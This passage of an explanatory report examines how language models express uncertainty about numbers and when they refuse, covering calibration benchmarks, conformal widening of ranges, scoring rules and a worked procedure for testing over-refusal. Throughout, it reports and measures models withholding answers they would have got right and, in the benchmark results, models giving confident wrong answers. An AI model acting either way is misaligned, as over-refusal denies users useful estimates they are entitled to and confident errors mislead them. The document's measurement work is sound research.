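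Models usually make their ranges too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on FermiEval, their benchmark of 1,000 estimation questions from a school science competition. Each answer is a power of ten, such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time.

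Asking for more confidence hardly helped. The table gives the interval coverage for GPT-4o-mini.

| Confidence requested | Ranges the model stated | Ranges built from its probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, Epstein and colleagues took the probability the model gave to each power of ten and added the most likely powers to the range until their total probability reached the requested confidence. These ranges contained the true value far more often, so the model's probabilities held more information about its uncertainty than the ranges it stated. But the average interval score at the 90% level worsened from 28 to 33.

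Epstein and colleagues explain this by assuming that each time a model answers, it works from only a slice of its full distribution and ignores the tails. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, the three stated ranges should contain the truth 59%, 62% and 64% of the time, which is close to what GPT-4o-mini achieved. The explanation fits the flat pattern, but other causes could also produce it.

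Larger and newer models have the same problem. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 statistics about health, personality, jobs and pay. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. More reasoning made the ranges wider but did not significantly increase how often they contained the true value. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 about 10%.

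The questions may exaggerate the problem. The researchers calculated the statistics from raw data, so most of these figures, unlike the population of Lyon, have probably never been published. One sample question is about the share of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", but it doesn't define "extremely high". It also calls for a "95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as a survey's sampling error, usually a much narrower range than the model's own uncertainty.

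Between 12% and 17% of GPT-5.2's responses and about 25% of Haiku's contained no usable estimate, mostly because the model declined to estimate or asked for clarification. Hobor and colleagues consider most of these responses appropriate, but warn that a model that answers only the easier questions will look more accurate than it is. Gemini 3 Pro's median error was 16% when it left out more than a fifth of the questions and 21% when it answered them all.

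The newest models still give unreliable ranges even when they can analyse data instead of relying on memory. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models tables of artificial data and the tools to estimate one variable's effect on another. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both from September 2026. Their 95% ranges contained the true effect too rarely on both of the benchmark's exams. In three-quarters of the misses, the range was centred close to the true effect but was too narrow. Astra was best at judging when an answer was possible, but its ranges put it fourth on the harder exam.

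A good estimate is useful even when the range around it is bad. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates of 178 statistics with estimates from small random samples of the underlying data. The models were roughly as accurate as estimates from five sampled records, such as five patients or five job adverts. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the true value than the five-record estimate on 74% of health statistics, 51% of financial ones and 37% of those about jobs. Combining its estimates with the five records gave a better result than the records alone about 70% of the time in all three fields, so a refusal would have withheld useful information.

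The models' confidence was a much poorer guide, as Renda and colleagues found only a weak link between how sure a model was and how accurate it was. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks for numeric forecasts as ranges, checks whether models give wider ranges when their estimates are less accurate. If they don't, the ranges can't help a user tell a good estimate from a poor one.

### Widening the ranges

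A developer who has questions with known answers can use conformal prediction to correct ranges that are consistently too narrow. Epstein and colleagues apply this method in four steps.

1. They ask the model for ranges on n calibration questions whose answers they know.
2. For each question they calculate s = max(L − y, y − U), where y is the truth. This is how far the truth lies outside the range, and it is negative if the truth lies inside.
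3. They sort these values from smallest to largest and take number k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, rounding up. Call this value q.
4. For each new question, they lower the bottom of the model's range by q and raise the top by q.

With 19 cities and α = 0.1, k is 18, so q is the second-largest miss. If that miss is 35,000, the range of 430,000 to 440,000 becomes 395,000 to 475,000. It now contains 460,000, so its score improves from 410 to 80.

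The corrected ranges contain the truth at least 90% of the time, however flawed the model is, as long as the new questions come from the same pool as the calibration questions. This guarantee is an average across questions, so ranges for obscure towns may miss far more often than ranges for capitals. It also doesn't extend to rainfall questions if the correction was based on populations.

On FermiEval, the correction brought interval coverage close to the requested level for every model and lowered the average score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. But the corrected ranges can be too wide to be useful. GPT-4o-mini's average score at the 99% level fell from 238 to 109, measured in powers of ten. If 1% of the corrected ranges miss, the score equals the average width plus twice the average distance of those misses. In that case, a score of 109 means that either the average range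 spans at least 36 powers of ten or the missed answers lie, on average, at least that far outside their ranges. With 500 calibration questions, which is half of the benchmark, the amount added to every 99% range depends on the fifth-largest miss. FermiEval's answers run from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰, so a few extreme questions can make the ranges too wide for all the others.

To avoid adding the same amount to every range, Hobor and colleagues divide each error by the width of the model's range and find the value q in the same way. The new range extends q times the original width on either side of the estimate, so a model that gives a wider range for a harder question gets a larger correction. This also brought interval coverage close to 95% in most cases.

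They report that q was typically between 2 and 5 and conclude that ranges must become two to five times as wide. But in their formula the range extends q widths on both sides, which makes it 2q times as wide, so the true factor is 4 to 10. They also recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each model and subject, but a 95% range needs at least 19. With only 15, step 3 requires a sixteenth value, which doesn't exist.

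Someone chatting with a model about Lyon has no calibration questions, so the developer or the application has to make the correction.

### Stating confidence in a fixed margin

Models can also be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released up to mid-2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

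One of the sets, LifeEval, asks for an uncertain number, the age at which a person will die. The model predicts this from the person's sex and current age, then states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables.

For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the real probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but not enough, so they were overconfident about precise predictions and underconfident about loose ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

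Underconfidence about loose estimates could cause over-refusal even without any training against fabricated citations. An application using Che and colleagues' answer threshold of 82% would withhold an answer with a stated confidence of 80.5%, even though the answer's real probability of being correct is 92.0%.

The five models sold as reasoning models did much better. The gap between their confidence and the real probability averaged 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the others. Their predictions had an average success probability of 54.2%, close to the 56.8% that the best possible answers would have reached.

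LifeEval is unusually favourable to estimates. Its uncertainty comes from human lifespans, which life tables describe, and the models may have seen those tables in training. With Lyon, the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's own knowledge. Still, the result suggests a model may answer "How likely is it that you are within 10%?" better than "Give a 95% range", though none of these studies asked the same questions both ways. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 responses such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them.

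### Giving less precise answers

A model can also express uncertainty by leaving out the details it doubts, without mentioning confidence. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) introduced GRANOLA, a way of testing models based on this idea. Each question has correct answers at several levels of detail, and more specific correct answers score higher. For example, the correct answers to "Who is the author of *The Golden Gate*?" are "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". The paper also proposes DRAG, a method that samples several answers from the model and combines them into the most specific answer consistent with them.

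Ellinger and Groh trained models to do this in a single response. They asked each model 20 times for the dates and places of birth and death of famous people, and used the most specific answer that at least 16 responses agreed on as the training answer. If the responses gave different days in 1879, the training answer was 1879. It was "I don't know" only if the responses agreed on nothing, whereas the standard method for teaching refusal would have used "I don't know" whenever the exact date was wrong. They also added questions on other subjects and checked whether the model could tell the right answer to these from false ones.

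To score the results, they measured how much an answer narrows down a period of 1,000 years. An answer that leaves Ω years open earns

log(1000/Ω) / log(1000 × 365),

which is 1 for an exact day, 0.54 for a year, 0.36 for a decade and 0.18 for a century. A wrong answer earns −1 and no answer earns 0. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about the day, 90% about the year and 99% about the century. On average the day earns −0.40, the year 0.39 and the century 0.17, so the model should give the year.

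Many wrong dates contained the correct year. When the researchers removed the day and month from the answers of Ministral, a small open model, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 75%. After training, the average score for dates, on a scale where a perfect answer earns 100, rose from −24 to 30 for Ministral and from 20 to 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four models, improved from −3 to 16, but cutting its original answers to the year would have given 30. This comparison favors cutting, because the researchers chose the best level of precision after seeing the test results.

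Ranges suit numbers better than fixed levels of detail do. The years 1899 and 1901 fall in different decades and, in everyday usage, different centuries, and 399,000 and 401,000 have different first digits. With fixed levels, a model uncertain between two such close values would have to give a much vaguer answer than necessary, or none. "Around 1900" covers both years, and "about 400,000" covers both of the other numbers. *Granuscore* (2026), which Ellinger and Groh developed with colleagues, measures how specific an answer is without fixed levels, but it measures wording, so it can't be used to tell whether an estimate is close enough.

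Training a model to give less precise answers can also cause the opposite of over-refusal, where the model gives wrong answers to questions it used to abstain on. After this training, Gemma's share of correct answers rose from 25% to 36% on kinds of question left out of training. But its original responses won 47% of comparisons and the new ones 14% under a rule that ranks a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the original model won, it had abstained and the trained model had answered wrongly.

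## How to test whether refusals are justified when the answers can be checked

A refusal looks the same whether the model is withholding a good estimate or a wild guess. When the true answers are known, a tester can tell the two apart by making the model answer the questions it refused. Researchers have used most of this test on trivia questions, and it also works for numeric questions if the tester changes the grading.

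### The procedure

1. Collect numeric questions with known answers and keep them out of the training data.
2. Before running anything, fix the tolerance (how far an answer may be from the truth and still count as right) and the penalty λ for a wrong answer. The penalty sets the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ).
3. Put the questions to the model before and after its training against fabricated citations, using the same prompt both times.
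4. Ask the trained model the questions it refused again, this time with no option to refuse, and grade the answers.
5. Sort the refused questions into groups by the model's confidence, measured without looking at whether the forced answers were right.
6. Compare each group's forced-answer accuracy with the answer threshold. Above the threshold, the refusals in that group lost points on average. Below it, they saved points.

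Steps 5 and 6 use groups because one correct forced answer doesn't show that a refusal was a mistake. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of ten questions will get about three right, but when λ = 1 it should still refuse all ten. A count of refused questions that the model then answers correctly includes these lucky guesses.

### An example with 1,000 questions

In this invented example, a tester asks a model 1,000 questions, counts an answer as right if it is within 10% of the truth, and sets λ = 1, so the answer threshold is 0.5. Before training, the model answers every question and gets 615 right and 385 wrong, for a score of 230. After training, it answers only 300 and gets 270 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 240, so the training looks like a small improvement.

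The tester then makes the trained model answer the other 700 questions and sorts them by confidence.

| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Points for answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered after training | 300 | 270 | 0.90 | +240 |
| Refused, high confidence | 250 | 210 | 0.84 | +170 |
| Refused, low confidence | 450 | 135 | 0.30 | −180 |

The model lost 170 points by refusing the 250 high-confidence questions and saved 180 by refusing the 450 low-confidence ones. Its overall score rose by 10 points, even though it now withheld hundreds of answers it would have got right. If it had refused only the low-confidence questions, it would have scored 410, the best result possible without splitting the groups further.

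A tester who skipped the sorting would miss the problem. The model gets 345 of the 700 forced answers right, or 49%, just under the 50% threshold, so the refusals as a whole would seem justified.

Whether the refusals are justified also depends on the penalty. With λ = 9 the threshold is 0.9, and answering the high-confidence questions would lose 150 points, so the model would be right to refuse them. With λ = 4.5 the threshold is about 0.82, and answering them would gain only 30 points. At that penalty, 250 questions are too few to tell whether the model should answer, because an observed accuracy of 0.84 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 0.79 and 0.88. When Che and colleagues made their collapsed model answer the easy questions, they guarded against this kind of error by calculating a lower 95% confidence limit for its accuracy on each of the 500 questions. In each of their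 three runs, the limit was above the answer threshold for at least 432 questions.

A model's answers to questions on the same subject also tend to be right or wrong together. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) recommends keeping all questions about one image together when estimating the margin of error. The tester could do the same with all the numeric questions about one city.

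### Tolerances and disputed answers

The right kind of tolerance depends on the quantity. A tolerance of 10% suits populations, but 10% of the year 1901 is 190 years, so dates need a tolerance in years. Temperatures near zero need one in degrees. The tester should also include some questions that only an exact number can answer, such as requests for phone numbers. Refusing those is usually correct, and a model that starts guessing the answers has a different problem from over-refusal.

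Some "known" answers are open to dispute. For example, it is unclear whether the figure of 460,000 for Lyon in 1901 includes the suburbs. *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues' survey of research on abstention, describes datasets of such questions. AmbigQA's questions have several possible answers, and the answers to SituatedQA's depend on when and where someone asks. A tester can state the year and the boundary in the question, and accept an answer that is close enough to any defensible source. If the sources disagree by more than the tolerance, it is better to drop the question.

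Out-of-date answers cause a similar problem. If the tester asks for a city's population "now" and checks the reply against this year's figure, the model may fail because its training data ended two years ago. The tester can avoid this by asking about a past year.

Mistakes in the reference answers tend to make refusals look more justified than they are. If 5% of the references are wrong and the tester marks right answers to those questions as errors, a true accuracy of 0.86 is measured as about 0.82. When λ = 4.5, the answer threshold is also about 0.82, so a group that is clearly above the threshold appears to be right at it.

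### Making the model answer

In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran each model twice. In the first run, the model could refuse. In the second, they gave it only the questions it had refused, with a system prompt that required an answer.

Changing the prompt can make a model much more or less willing to answer. When offered a refusal, the larger model that Che and colleagues used at the start answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the offer. But a new prompt can also change the answers. A model told to "just give a number" may skip the reasoning that would have led it to a good estimate, and its forced-answer accuracy will then be too low.

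Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) show this effect on a small scale in *Alignment for Honesty*. They collected 1,000 questions that LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open model, answered correctly, then added an instruction allowing it to say it didn't know. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96.8%, but the model refused only 1.5% of the questions, so more than half of the loss came from wrong answers.

A tester can check for this by also using the forcing prompt on the questions the model answered willingly. In the example, the model got 270 of those 300 right. If it gets only 240 right with the forcing prompt, the prompt lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points, and the results for the refused questions are probably also too low. The prompt should also leave the model as much room to reason as it had before.

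A tester could look up the answers the model gave before training instead of forcing it to answer now. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test a method that has a model re-examine its own answers. It compares every abstention with the answer the same model gives by ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and calls a withheld correct answer "lost value". For one version of the method, only 31.3% of the abstentions were on questions that ordinary reasoning got wrong.

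About 69% of the withheld answers were right. As a group, those refusals lost points at λ = 1, but they gained points if a wrong answer lost more than about 2.2 times what a right one earned. The refusals were also far from random, since about 31% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with the model's overall error rate of about 13% with ordinary reasoning.

Comparing refusals with earlier answers can mislead when training has changed which questions the model can answer correctly. Suppose the original model got 230 of the 250 high-confidence questions right, and the trained model gets 210 right when forced to answer. Using the original answers would then overstate how many correct answers were lost to refusals, because the trained model can no longer give about 20 of them. It makes sense to run the forced test on both versions and report both results.

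### Grading hedged answers and ranges

Models often refuse and answer in the same reply. Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention, such as when a response declines the question and then adds what the answer might be. A model asked about Lyon might reply, "I have no reliable figure, but it was probably about 450,000."

Yang and colleagues classified any response containing a phrase such as "I'm not able to" as "I don't know". If the response also contained the right answer, they called it "loosely correct" and included it in the model's accuracy, so one response could count as both a refusal and a correct answer. This could considerably inflate the measured rate of over-refusal on uncertain numbers, where a model should often express doubt and still give a figure.

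*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has stricter grading instructions about hedging. A language model acts as judge and must mark a wrong answer as wrong even if it begins with "I think". Correct answers can't contain hedging either, so the judge might reject "about 460,000, though I am not certain". The instructions have no rule for ranges.

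They also require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so how much error the judge accepts depends on how someone happened to write the reference. With a reference of "120k", the judge should accept 115k and 124k and reject 113k. A reference of "460,000" allows answers from 455,000 to 465,000 but excludes "about 450,000", which is only 2% off. If the reference gave the full census count, only that exact count would pass.

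A simpler method separates the questions that such instructions combine. The tester first checks whether the response contains a figure the user could act on. If it does, the response counts as an answer, however much doubt it expresses, and a program compares the figure with the truth. If it doesn't, the response counts as a refusal. The tester can record any expressed doubt separately.

Ranges need their own grading rule. A range can count as right if it contains the truth and both its ends are within the tolerance. If the truth is 460,000 and the tolerance is 10%, "between 430,000 and 500,000" passes and "between 400,000 and 520,000" fails. With a tolerance of 15%, both pass. Grading only the midpoint is a poor choice because "between zero and 920,000" would count as exactly right. The interval score avoids a sharp cut-off, but its points are not on the same scale as λ, so the tester should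 report it separately.

When a language model grades the answers, its errors may lean in one direction. Zhang and colleagues compared their model judge with human graders on 300 responses and found 91% agreement. The judge wrongly accepted one response and wrongly rejected 25. A judge with this bias makes forced answers look less accurate than they are, which makes refusals look more justified.

### Measuring confidence separately

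The tester has to sort the refusals by a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on whether the forced answers were right. Sorting them by correctness would produce one group with an accuracy of 1 and another with an accuracy of 0, so any model that had ever withheld a correct answer would appear to refuse without justification.

A tester can ask the model each question ten more times and count how many of its answers fall within 10% of their median. Answers that all fall between 440,000 and 470,000 would score ten out of ten, while answers ranging from 50,000 to two million might score two. The tester then grades a forced answer that was not included in the count. Comparing answers with the median works better than sorting them into sets of matching answers, because 460,000 is within 10% of both 420,000 and 500,000, which are too far apart to match each other.

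Zhang and colleagues use four other measures:

- the average log-probability the model assigns to the words of its answer
- the probability it gives to "True" when someone asks whether its answer is true
- semantic entropy, which is low when ten further answers mean the same thing
- a probe, which predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer is right

The tester has to train the probe on graded answers to questions that are not in the test. Semantic entropy groups answers that imply one another, so for estimates the tester would need to compare the numbers instead.

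How often a model refuses is a poor measure of whether its refusals are justified. A model that has learned to withhold good estimates will consistently refuse questions it could have answered well, so its refusal rate would make it seem to know nothing about them. Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times and recorded the share of responses that were not refusals, which was useful for studying refusal itself.

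Measuring confidence before training helps because training can distort later measurements. When Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer more accurately, the first three measures often became worse at distinguishing Llama-3.1-8B's right answers from its wrong ones. A probe refitted after training held up much better.

### Prudence and over-conservativeness

Many evaluations need a person to label in advance which questions the model should answer and which it should decline. Wen and colleagues list several scores based on such labels. These scores are little help with estimates, because every question in the test has a true answer. A labeller would mark them all as answerable, and even sensible refusals would count as mistakes.

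Yang and colleagues based the labels on what the model could do. They compared its responses before and after training it to admit ignorance, and defined two scores:

- Over-conservativeness is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training that it refuses afterwards.
- Prudence is calculated over the questions that the model got right neither before nor after training. It is the share of these that the model refuses after training.

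The honesty score is the average of prudence and 100% minus over-conservativeness. A model that never refuses scores 0% on both prudence and over-conservativeness, so its honesty score is 50%.

They fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 trivia questions in several ways. The table shows results on further questions from the same collection, TriviaQA.

| Training | Prudence, % | Over-conservativeness, % | Honesty, % | Accuracy, % |
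| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| None, but told it may say it doesn't know | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| "I don't know" for unknown questions | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| The same, with confidence in words before known answers | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Right answers and "I don't know" in proportion to past success | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Accuracy fell by only 2.4 points with the plain "I don't know" training, far less than in most other fine-tuning experiments. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if any of ten responses was right, whereas Cheng and colleagues required all ten. The model in the last row has the highest honesty score, but it refused the most questions it used to get right. On questions from another source, it refused 24% of them.

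Yang and colleagues also tested the models on scientific literature, with 1,000 questions about papers from 2023 that the model could not have seen. The untrained model refused none of them, while the fine-tuned models, which had trained only on trivia, refused between 34% and 87%. This is good evidence that abstention can spread between subjects, but it spread from general facts to papers, whereas training against fabricated citations starts with papers.

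In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the forced answers match the ones the model gave before training. The model then refuses 355 of the 385 questions it used to get wrong, so its prudence is 92%. It also refuses 345 of the 615 it used to get right, so its over-conservativeness is 56%. Its honesty score rises from 50% to 68%, although it now withholds more than half of its right answers.

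The honesty score does not include λ, but it implies a value for it. If the model's answers do not change, each wrong answer it withholds raises prudence by 1/385, and each right answer it withholds raises over-conservativeness by 1/615. Refusing a group of questions therefore improves the score whenever the group's accuracy is below 61.5%, the model's accuracy before training. A model that was right 90% of the time would improve its honesty score by refusing questions it had an 85% chance of getting right. Such a strict standard might suit medical questions, but the score also applies it to questions like the population of Lyon.

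### How single scores disagree

The next table compares the model before training, the model after training and the best policy from the example. The F-score, which SimpleQA uses to rank models on short factual questions, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of answered questions that are correct.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Best policy |
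| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score at λ = 1 | 230 | 240 | 410 |
| Right answers, % of all questions | 61.5 | 27.0 | 48.0 |
| Risk, % of answered questions | 38.5 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| F-score | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Honesty score, % | 50 | 68 | 80 |

The trained model ranks first by risk but last by both the share of right answers and the F-score. The F-score also makes the best policy look no better than never refusing. Each measure gives a refusal a different value relative to right and wrong answers, so a tester who reports only one has implicitly chosen a penalty. Risk is also undefined for a model that refuses everything, and *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* warns against recording that case as an error rate of zero.

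A model's score can also change without the model getting better at choosing what to refuse. Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. The models' F-scores differed between the most and least cautious prompts by 54% of their average value. Accuracy on the answered questions rose as the models became more cautious, mostly because they refused more questions.

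The proposed Refusal Index measures how well a model chooses which questions to refuse. It is the rank correlation between how likely the model is to refuse each question and how likely it is to answer it wrongly. It equals 1 if the model is always more inclined to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors. To estimate it, a tester needs only the counts of right and wrong answers among the answered and the refused questions, plus the assumption that the two likelihoods are related in the same way as the two variables in a two-dimensional bell curve.

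Ignoring direction, the index changed by an average of 18% across the cautious prompts, and by 42% for Gemma-3-12B. The average with direction included was only 7%, because rises in some models cancelled falls in others. The index was still much steadier than the F-score.

A model can have a high Refusal Index and still over-refuse. The trained model in the example has an index of about 0.64, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for the five models that Pan and colleagues list for questions drawn from Wikipedia. It ranks questions well but still refuses 250 that it would get right 84% of the time. The index describes the order in which a model would refuse questions, but over-refusal also depends on how many it refuses.

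### Comparing models at the same coverage

Zhang and colleagues describe two models that are hard to compare. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to refuse, because the second might also be 99% right on the 5% of answers it is most confident about.

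One solution is to compare models at the same coverage, which is the share of questions a model answers. If the confidence estimate is separate from the model, the tester can vary the confidence threshold to reach any coverage, then plot risk against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies this method to scientific claims and also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. A model trained to abstain usually has only one coverage, so the tester compares its risk with the other model's risk at that coverage.

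In the example, the trained model answers 30% of questions with a risk of 10%. If the original model is also wrong on 10% of its 300 most confident answers, then applying a confidence threshold to it would have worked as well as the training. Lowering that threshold until the model answers 55% of the questions would also bring back the 250 good estimates and raise the risk to only 12.7%.

When two models differ in risk at the same coverage, one may give better answers, or it may choose better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with the equation

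r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

Here c is coverage and r₀ is the share of questions the model got wrong before any abstention. Answering ability, G_ans, is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, G_dis, is the share of refused questions that the model had originally got wrong.

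In the example, r₀ = 0.385, c = 0.3, G_ans = 0 and G_dis = 355/700, or 0.507. The risk is then 1.283 − 0 − 1.183 = 0.10, which matches the 30 errors in 300 answers.

The model's distinguishing ability of 51% was close to the maximum possible. It had only 385 wrong answers to withhold, so with 700 refusals it could score at most 55%. Refusing that many questions meant losing at least 315 right answers. The model lost 345, so imperfect choice accounts for only 30, and most of the damage came from refusing too often. A developer who saw these figures would adjust how readily the model refuses, not its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

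### What training to abstain adds

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for all nine combinations of three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three collections of factual questions. They first compared TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, with the original models plus a confidence threshold.

TruthRL's distinguishing ability averaged 84.3%. For the original models, a confidence threshold outside the model decided which answers to withhold. They reached 59.5% when confidence was measured by the probability of the answer's words, 74.8% when the models judged whether their own answers were true, and 84.6% with semantic entropy. With semantic entropy, the threshold therefore chose which answers to withhold as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL still had a lower risk because its answers had improved. Its answering ability averaged 5.1%, compared with about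 zero for the original models.

This led to a method called TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). The developer trains the model to answer correctly, giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including a refusal. A separate confidence estimate then determines which answers the user sees. The table compares TAPS with three methods that train a model to abstain. UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training to avoid a collapse into refusal. Each column uses the coverage of the method in its heading, and the risks are averages over the nine combinations.

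| Risk at matched coverage, % | R-Tuning | TruthRL | UCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained to abstain | 29.0 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Original model with a confidence threshold | 24.8 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| TAPS | 20.9 | 26.0 | 22.6 |

(The confidence estimates come from a probe, and TruthRL scores abstentions as 0.)

On these questions, a developer would have done better to use the original models with a threshold than to train for abstention with R-Tuning or UCPO. The results for TruthRL were closer. Across three versions of TruthRL's reward, TAPS had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. That advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on which TAPS was about 5 points better. TAPS was slightly worse on the other two models.

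TAPS has a clearer advantage in controlling how often the model answers. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and coverage moved by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In separate runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered almost every question when abstentions scored −1. Raising the score to −0.9 made coverage drop sharply, but further increases had little consistent effect. Abstentions did rise with the reward when Wei and colleagues let their model consult documents, so the reward can sometimes control coverage, but it seems unreliable when a model answers from memory.

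These experiments do not show how refusals spread from one kind of question to another, because Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind. They also graded answers as right or wrong, and most of the answers were names or other short facts. To apply the comparison to fabricated citations, a developer would train a model on references, test it on populations and dates, and check whether it answers more accurately than the original model at the same coverage.

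A confidence threshold can't repair a model that has already learned to refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a model trained with TruthRL and found that the probe could only remove more answers, because the model had produced none for the questions it declined. In the example, a threshold could lower coverage below 30% but not raise it back to 55%. To recover the 250 good estimates, the developer would have to make the model answer every question and then apply the threshold, or change the training.

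## How released models behave when unsure of a fact or figure

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and researchers had deliberately trained them to abstain. The assistants people use are larger, and published tests of them mostly cover short factual questions of all kinds, not just numeric ones. On such questions, some leading models still guess wrongly more often than they decline to answer, while Google's newest models decline more often.

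### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

The latest figures come from AA-Omniscience, the benchmark on which only three models scored above zero in 2025. The test, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without a search engine. The prompt asks for the answer without an explanation and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

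Another language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of each, the score is

100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and everything else earns nothing, so the answer threshold is 0.5. The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

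One of the paper's examples requires the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. "25" is graded as partially correct, "28.0" (13% too high) as incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" as not attempted. "25" and the non-attempt both score zero, although only "25" gives the user any information about coke. If a model can place the value at about 25 but can't supply the decimal, a precise guess will probably lose a point and an approximate answer will gain nothing.

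The scoring therefore gives a model no reason to offer estimates, because it would lose nothing by withholding every number it couldn't give to the last required digit. The grader's instructions are also inconsistent about precision. They require a number to match the reference to its last significant figure, but accept a height of 1.75 metres when the reference is 1.73.

### Results for the leading models

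The table combines results from the 2025 paper with later results from the company that runs the benchmark. The last column includes both partial answers and abstentions.

| Model | Tested | Score | Right, % | Wrong, % | Neither, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | −6 | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 5 | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | −10 | 39 | 49 | 12 |
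| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026 | 20 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 44 | at most 65 | at most 21 | at least 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026 | 46 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October 2026 | 48 | at most 66 | at most 18 | at least 16 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 54 | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026 | at most 46 | at most 48 | 2 to 4 | at least 50 |

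(The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons. Rounding makes one row add up to 101.)

Many of these numbers are calculated from the published ones. For October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *x* is its percentage of right answers, then x − 0.11(100 − x) = 54, so x is about 59. Argon and Opus 5.5 have limits because each is missing from the top three on one of the measures. Astra's limits are worked out the same way from the September results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-5.5's row comes from earlier Artificial Analysis results. The October version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

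Partial answers are probably only a small part of the last column. Jackson and colleagues report that the most cautious model in 2025 declined 58% of the questions. That must be Claude 4.5 Haiku, since no other model declined more than 35%, which leaves about 4% for its partial answers. If the share is similar for newer models, Carbon declined roughly a third of the questions and Fable 5.1 perhaps 6%.

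Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer about twice as often as it gave a partial answer or none. The ratio was about six to one for GPT-5.5. Carbon gave eight partial answers or abstentions for every wrong answer. A user is more likely to get a false answer from Fable 5.1 and no answer from Carbon, even though their scores are only eight points apart.

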